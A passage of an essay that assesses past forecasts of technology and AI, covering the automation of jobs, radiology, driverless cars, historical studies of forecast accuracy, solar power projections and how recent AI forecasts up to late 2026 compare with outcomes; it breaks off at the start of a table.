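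AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "sooner than we thought", but not every forecast moved earlier. According to Todd, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, slightly later than in the 2023 round, and AI solved one in 2026.

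*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute poll from April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median forecast for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming that it happens this century. Some of that 20-year gap is reasonable, because the later milestone covers far more kinds of work and sets a higher standard.

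### 47% of American jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. Many people read this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each job involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET measures of things that computers found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical program on the 70 judgements to estimate, from these measures, the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is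 the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their method does not account for employers, customers, wages, the price of equipment, regulation or political resistance. They gave the time frame as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors, whose estimated probability of automation was 94%, grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to 1.6 million in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of bank tellers, whose probability was 98%, fell by about a third. These figures are weak evidence of whether the study was right, because it did not forecast employment and the two decades it covered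 end in 2033.

Frey and Osborne's study did make technical mistakes, some overstating the risk of automation and others understating it. Frey and Osborne assumed that everyone with the same job title does the same work. In a 2016 OECD paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used a survey of what individual workers do, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne also gave writers and application software developers about a 4% probability of automation, and both groups now do much of their work with AI.

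Researchers can now test AI directly on work tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Success means work of minimally sufficient quality, and the figures do not measure how many employers use AI for these tasks.

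The value of such progress depends on how employers use AI. Suppose a task takes an employee 90 minutes without AI. With AI, the employee spends 20 minutes checking each result and redoes the failures. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the average task takes 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 47 minutes, about half as long as before. At 95% it takes about 25 minutes, 20 of which are spent checking. As the AI improves, the remaining time depends more on how much checking the law, insurers or managers require.

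### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do, but in giving this advice he also assumed that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists.

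Hospitals needed more radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay for radiologists was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his remark about radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, marks the forecast as missed and labels it "Radiologists obsolete", although it was a claim about reading images rather than about jobs.

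The five-year forecast was wrong partly because it overestimated what AI would be able to do, at least on hard and varied cases. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but most looked for only one or a few conditions, and many performed worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. On the 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test published in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later. The ten-year version of the forecast reaches its deadline this year, and models are now much better.

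Law and liability explain why hospitals keep radiologists even for the scans that AI reads well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 women, AI support cut doctors' readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found, but a radiologist still looked at every woman's scan. In the United States, regulators have cleared most AI products for reading scans as aids to a doctor, and some malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed.

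Demand also rose. In a study of three hospitals in Vancouver, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI took over all the image reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could do the same work with 64% of their radiologists. But if cheaper and faster readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before, because 1.56 × 0.64 ≈ 1. Of the three explanations, only demand would still protect radiologists' jobs if AI read every scan perfectly and no law prevented it from doing so.

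### Driverless cars

In 2014 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected that within five or six years cars would be able to drive people to their destinations while they slept. He allowed another two or three years for regulators to approve it. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi app Lyft, forecast use directly. In 2016 he expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

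Musk's date was almost right for some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, in a country where people make hundreds of millions of car trips daily.

Arizona shows that law caused little of the early delay in self-driving cars. Its governor invited companies to test them there in 2015 and imposed few rules, yet the public waited five more years for a service that covered only some suburbs. The main obstacle was the variety of rare situations on the road that a car without a driver has to handle safely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 also expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers later than those surveyed in 2016 had.

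The next obstacle was cost. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Law also affected Cruise, because California had suspended its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. But Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same rules, so the suspension mostly changed which company carried passengers.

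Driverless cars are therefore a weaker example of slow adoption than they seem. For most of the period, companies did not yet have a product that worked well enough to sell. Forecasters who had allowed many extra years for regulation would have predicted a more accurate date, but regulation was mostly not what caused the delay.

### Organisations as the limit on speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise from such cases in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products and the changes organisations make to benefit from them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods does not change the economy equally suddenly.

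Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Large gains came only after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained workers and managers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slower still in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They also think test results exaggerate how close AI is to replacing professionals. A bar exam, for instance, tests knowledge of the law because that is easier to test than the rest of a lawyer's job.

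Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to be as large as those of earlier general-purpose technologies, but spread over decades. Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected somewhat faster change. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

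AI capabilities had advanced a long way by November 2026, when the two published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they argue that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will determine how quickly the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but a hospital needs a radiologist to check a diagnosis, so such a gap would affect adoption.

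This argument leaves open how much of the work of adaptation AI could do itself. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that installed them in 1900, but AI can already rewrite a company's software and draft its procedures. It cannot license itself to practise medicine or persuade a reluctant board. The comparison with electricity is therefore weaker the more an industry's delay comes from redesigning work rather than from law or trust.

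### Faster use, and AI research as an exception

People have taken up AI faster than many forecasters expected. Todd notes that most forecasters on one panel had expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of capabilities, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

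These numbers are fair evidence against the idea that AI use must spread slowly, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about its effects. A company can buy AI for its programmers in a day without changing how it hires, sets prices or checks its work, and revenue does not show whether it has made those changes.

AI companies are a harder case for the argument. They need no medical licence or insurer's approval to use AI for research, their staff know the tools, and they can often measure the results with a test score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that these companies are close to fully handing over the execution of research to AI, including writing most research code and filtering training data. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents'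 effort for each workday of human labour. AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed, but it had come true at his own company a year later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, points out that even there, researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helps. It cites a pilot study in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before makes the 8% look too low, although six years of progress in two would require triple the pace.

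Views on this also depend on where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see the newest tools in use, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but they also work in the industry where AI is easiest to adopt and may expect other industries to adopt it faster than they will.

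If AI research does speed up inside a few companies, then hospitals and courts will soon have access to much better AI, but their rules and budgets will not have changed. The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for could then grow for several years, even while adoption rises quickly.

### Use, output and employment in late 2026

AI use at work is now common in the United States but often shallow. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. About a quarter of businesses use it, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey.

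A rough calculation shows why the effect on national output is still hard to see. If workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks and it saved a quarter of the time on each, they would save about 1.4% of their working time. Over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which is small compared with the usual variation in productivity growth.

So far AI has probably added more to output through the construction of data centres than through its use. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that this construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

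Like most forecasters, Todd had expected AI to have no large effects on total employment by now, and finds that it has had none. Younger workers may be an exception. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the drop. So few people are of that age and in those occupations that the drop would barely affect national employment figures.

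## What studies of past technology forecasts found

Forecasts of nuclear power, the spread of nuclear weapons and world population all failed badly, but a writer can always pick failures that suit a thesis. Studies that score a whole list of forecasts are harder to slant this way because they have to count the successes too.

*Forecasting* (1978), by the political scientist William Ascher, reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Ascher concluded that a forecaster's core assumptions affect accuracy more than the choice of method does. For example, if electricity demand grows 3% a year, a simple extrapolation and an elaborate model that both assume 7% will both be far too high. He also described "assumption drag", in which forecasters keep an assumption after newer data have contradicted it.

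### Hit rates and the rules behind them

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each prediction from 1, for a remarkable one that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?". About 45% averaged 2 or better. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list alone and judged 49% of the predictions correct and another 25% close.

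Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. According to Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. They also gave odds of between 1:5 and 5:1 to a separate list of "less likely" innovations, which suggests that they gave each of the original 100 a probability above 83%.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as accurate if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something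 would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, skipping any they did not feel competent to judge. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, was selling one or was using one experimentally.

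Japan has the longest record of technology forecasts. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts about every five years on developments over the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. For *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), published by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), panels judged which developments listed in the first two surveys had happened by 1996.

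| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Date right to within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |
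| NISTEP, first survey | 588 topics from 1971 | True by 1996 | 26%, or 64% with partly true topics |
| NISTEP, second survey | 549 topics from 1976 | True by 1996 | 21%, or 63% with partly true topics |

Much of the spread in these results comes from different rules for counting a forecast as correct. If someone forecast in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020 and it appeared in 2005, the forecast would be correct by Kott and Perconti's rule but wrong by the rule of Fye and colleagues, which allows only the years from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If the weapon appeared in 2024, the forecast would be wrong by the first rule and correct by the second. The Japanese figures are also somewhat inflated, because the panels included topics with a predicted date after 1996 only if those topics had already come true at least in part, which added successes but no failures.

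### Computing was easier to forecast

Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication correct, but less than about half of those in each of the other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average accuracy score of 0.87 for the 38 forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

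Albright's explanation is that computing had steady trends towards higher performance and lower cost, which were already visible in 1967. If so, giving most weight to technical drivers was a good choice for forecasts of computing, the field AI belongs to. Kott and Perconti are more cautious and write that the reasons for the gap are "far from obvious".

Outside computing, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed for both technical and non-technical reasons. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, which nobody knows how to induce. Another predicted the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out such explosions, so the idea was feasible, but fallout, cost and politics ended it. Albright's panel gave both kinds of failed forecast low ratings and did not record why they failed.

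### Forecasts of feasibility and forecasts of use

Few studies let readers compare how accurately forecasters predict what a technology can do and how much people will use it. Kott and Perconti scored only feasibility, to keep technology separate from military politics, because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity. TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, provides one of the few scores for use alone. According to Kott and Perconti, its average error was at most about three years over a ten-year horizon, which is a good result, but the figure comes from the head of the project.

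The first Japanese survey, from 1971, provides the best comparison within one study. By 1996, 20% of its 40 topics about what society wanted from information systems had fully come true, compared with 43% of its 65 topics about the technology itself. If topics that had partly come true are included, the order reverses, with 70% for social demands and 62% for technology. Technology often comes into use only in some places or for some people, so forecasts of use were less often exactly right but no further from the truth.

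Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead on technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins separates a technology's existence from its adoption. For example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Forecasts of the economy were the least accurate, and trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. A forecaster who adds an economic driver to a technical model may therefore be adding the element that people predict least accurately.

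### Why Japanese forecasts failed

The Japanese follow-ups are the only studies here that systematically recorded why forecasts failed. For each topic that had not come true, the panels considered five main reasons: technical problems, cost, social problems, too little need, and the arrival of a rival technology. Legal obstacles have no category of their own, so they would probably count as social problems.

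Yokoo (2011), *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, covers the first five surveys and lists technical problems as generally the most frequent reason forecasts failed. In medicine and health, they account for more than 75% of failures, including an HIV vaccine that experts had expected by 2003. Cost matters more in energy, transport, construction and space, where it is sometimes the most common reason. In the fourth and fifth surveys, rival technologies had overtaken about 30% of the failed topics, including a worldwide network built on ISDN, an early standard for digital telephone lines.

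Non-technical causes were prominent in the failed energy forecasts. In the second survey, technical problems, cost and social problems each played about the same part in these failures. The experts answered that survey soon after the oil crisis and expected a range of substitutes for oil, but substitutes such as liquefied coal cost too much once oil prices settled. Social problems were the main obstacle for the nuclear topics.

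The mix of causes behind failed forecasts depends on what the survey asked. The first two surveys included more topics about society, and social problems and lack of need explain a larger share of their failures. The technical share grew as later surveys asked more about basic science. The panels may also have leaned towards technical explanations, since most of their members were specialists in the field. Some failures could also fit more than one category. If a laboratory lacked the money to solve a technical problem, for example, the cause could be recorded as either technical or financial.

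Later Delphi surveys were not more accurate. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, reported that 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come true about 20 years later, but only 10% of the fifth's. The institute's latest follow-up, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the 1990s surveys and found that about 70% had at least partly come true. Unlike earlier follow-ups, it distinguished topics that came true because the technology was ready from those that came true because people needed them.

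### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil made dated predictions by extending exponential trends in computing. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers recruited online scored 172 statements from the 2009 predictions, in random order, and found about as many right as wrong. According to Hines, Kurzweil himself judged 78% of the predictions exactly right and 3% wrong. A commenter on the volunteers' results suggested that one reason for such gaps is that charitable readers tend to call a vague prediction basically true.

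*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that 34 volunteers scored 105 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and found more than half strongly wrong. These predictions did considerably worse than his predictions for 2009.

Kurzweil's predictions included large misses on both hardware and social uptake, though the volunteers did not group the statements this way. He expected computers to do most of the driving by 2019. He also expected a $4,000 computer to match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. The graphics chips available for that money in 2019 were at least a hundred times slower. His errors therefore came from expecting a technical trend to keep accelerating as well as from ignoring laws and habits.

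### Whether the errors lean one way

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Mullins. The two findings are not independent, because Mullins worked on both studies and used the same method. Both findings also leave out events that have never happened, because measuring an error in years requires the date of the event. Suppose that of 100 forecast events, 30 come earlier than predicted, 30 come later and 40 never come. The 60 measurable errors are evenly split, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too early.

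The Japanese surveys clearly leaned towards optimism. The fifth and sixth surveys, about five years apart, had 382 topics in common, and the average predicted date for these moved 6.3 years later, from 2006.8 to 2013.1. The predicted date moved at least three years later for 342 topics and at least three years earlier for only two. Topics that had already come true probably left the list, which exaggerates the delay, but most topics were not due until after the sixth survey.

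Experts were sometimes too pessimistic. In the sixth survey they predicted that cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell would be possible by 2015, but a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep shortly after the survey. Yokoo reports that of 46 life-science topics that experts in the fifth survey had forecast for after 2010, 29 had come at least partly true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo notes that a Delphi survey publishes the median answer, so it can leave out the forecasts of the few experts who foresee a breakthrough.

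Several weaknesses of these studies affect how much they can prove:

- The scorers know what happened, and may read a vague forecast to fit it. Kott and Perconti admit that their experts had to guess what some forecasters had meant.
- Some lists contain opposites. Kott and Perconti's includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry high-power lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that they would not have laser weapons, so no outcome could have given it a perfect score.
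- None of the studies counts important technologies that nobody forecast.
- Researchers drop what they cannot check. Mullins verified only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess.
- Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* adds that there is usually no baseline for comparison. A hit rate of 45% could be poor for safe predictions and excellent for bold ones.

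Even with these allowances, the studies give fair evidence that experts were often too optimistic about long-range technology outside computing. They give much weaker evidence that this was because they neglected politics or the economy. The Japanese panels usually blamed the technology, and the other studies recorded no causes that could settle the question.

### Solar power

An average over many fields can hide a consistent bias in one of them. The International Energy Agency's projections of solar power are a well-known example. According to pv magazine, a solar trade publication, a study of every edition of the agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were far too low. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's main scenario that year had annual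 solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world installed more than 450 gigawatts in 2024.

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, discusses his colleague Auke Hoekstra's chart of successive International Energy Agency outlooks. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. This repeated mistake is a clear case of Ascher's assumption drag.

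A forecaster who assumes that annual installations will stay flat will also underestimate how fast costs fall. The cost of a solar panel tends to drop by a roughly constant share each time the total number ever made doubles, which is known as Wright's law. Suppose the share is 20%, and the world has 100 gigawatts of panels and adds 20 in the first year. If it keeps adding 20 a year, the total triples in ten years and panels become 30% cheaper. If additions instead grow 25% a year, the total rises to 765 gigawatts and panels become 48% cheaper, which attracts more buyers.

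In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that climate researchers use. They averaged a fall of 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall leaves 77% of the original cost and a 15% fall leaves 20%, so the average projection implied a 2020 cost almost four times the actual cost.

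Policy and finance explain part of the shortfall in the agency's projections. Its main scenario was a conditional forecast that included only policies governments had already adopted or announced, and governments went on to adopt more. In 2022, the agency forecast 76% more growth in renewable power than it had two years earlier and pointed to a wave of new policies, according to Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that new assumptions about the cost of borrowing had already raised the agency's outlook significantly in 2020.

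The agency also gave too much weight to one non-technical shock. In May 2020 it expected the pandemic to badly disrupt new renewable projects, but the effects were largely over after the first quarter. A year later it raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%.

Forecasts of solar power probably erred more by underrating the fall in costs than by assuming cautious policies. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the agency's most progressive scenarios were far too low. Scenarios with ambitious policies should have come close if cautious policy assumptions had been the main problem. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace, which strongly favours solar power, also underestimated its growth.

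Nobody can divide the forecast error exactly between technology and policy, because policy caused much of the learning that lowered costs. Germany and China subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive, and the extra production made them cheaper for everyone. A forecaster who extended the cost trend would have captured much of the effect of those subsidies without predicting them.

The solar record supports extending technical trends when forecasting the use of AI as well as its feasibility, since the agency was forecasting solar installations. But solar power was unusually easy to adopt. A solar farm feeds the same electricity into the same grid as a coal plant, so its customers do not have to change how they work, whereas a hospital or court that adopts AI usually has to.

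## How AI forecasts have fared since 2021

The AI forecasts of the past five years are a more direct test than the older studies, because they concern the same technology and many came with numbers or probabilities. Four sets are detailed enough to score by what they were about:

- Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a year-by-year story that he wrote with the same method as *AI 2027*.
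- The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts.
- The same institute has polled a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes.
- In another survey, 413 people forecast AI progress during 2025.

Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025, and in his October 2026 review he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. The table lists forecasts from all of these sources and from *AI 2027*, grouped by target.

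| Target | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of what happened at the mathematical olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Capability | AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Capability | Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
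| Capability | Survey median, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Right |
| Capability | Survey median, for 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 81% | Too fast |
| Capability | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | The scenario's overall pace | 70–90% of that pace by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Revenue | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
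| Revenue | Superforecasters, 2025 | $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Use | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | More than a billion people use AI | Too low |
| Economy | Kokotajlo, 2021 | No faster world growth from AI by 2026 | None visible | Right |
| Economy | Most of the panel, 2025 | No large effect on output or employment yet | None visible | Right |
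| Politics | Kokotajlo, 2021 | American chip export controls by 2024 | October 2022 | Right, but late |
| Politics | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | China starts to pool its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |
| Politics | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | No forceful American intervention before 2027 | Export-control order in June 2026 | Too late |

These fourteen are a selection, so the number of verdicts of each kind means little. The pattern within each target is more informative.

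### Capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. Three were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts gave them 24.6%.

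The superforecasters' probabilities were 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000. But they were not, because faster progress in language models would raise every score. Depending on how closely the questions were linked, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The forecasters in the tournament therefore made one large mistake about the pace of AI and repeated it in four answers.

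The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. These forecasters therefore underrated AI, which had steady trends and heavy investment, but overrated two technologies that needed cheap power and paying customers.

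A formula that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change both did better than individual forecasters across the 38 questions. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits both formulas.

One-year forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 2025 survey with the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs.

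Forecasters who stress technical drivers did well in that survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The project named only staff who agreed to share their results, so the average result across its staff may be worse. On the questions where these three did worst, they had expected faster progress than occurred.

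Errors grew again in forecasts for 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also tended to project percentage scores by adding points instead of multiplying. If a score had doubled from 2% to 4% in six months, he would think of a later equivalent gain as 10% to 12%, when it should have been 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

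The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 put AI's solution of a famous open problem 29 years away, and it took less than two. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

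The panel was still too cautious in the spring of 2026. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long AI's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the poll opened, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which would be a return to the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025. On May 8, before the poll closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

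Superforecasters may have learned more than experts from these misses. In the same poll, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date, although they had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament.

Forecasting itself is another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an October 2025 report on its test of AI forecasters, cited two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

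The exceptions were people close to the AI industry. Todd finds that reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. The AI Futures Project also overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most other forecasters underestimated it.

### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

The project has changed its dates several times since *AI 2027*. The table shows median dates from the project's two main forecasters. The first three rows are for the automated coder, and the last is for the superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone.

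| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
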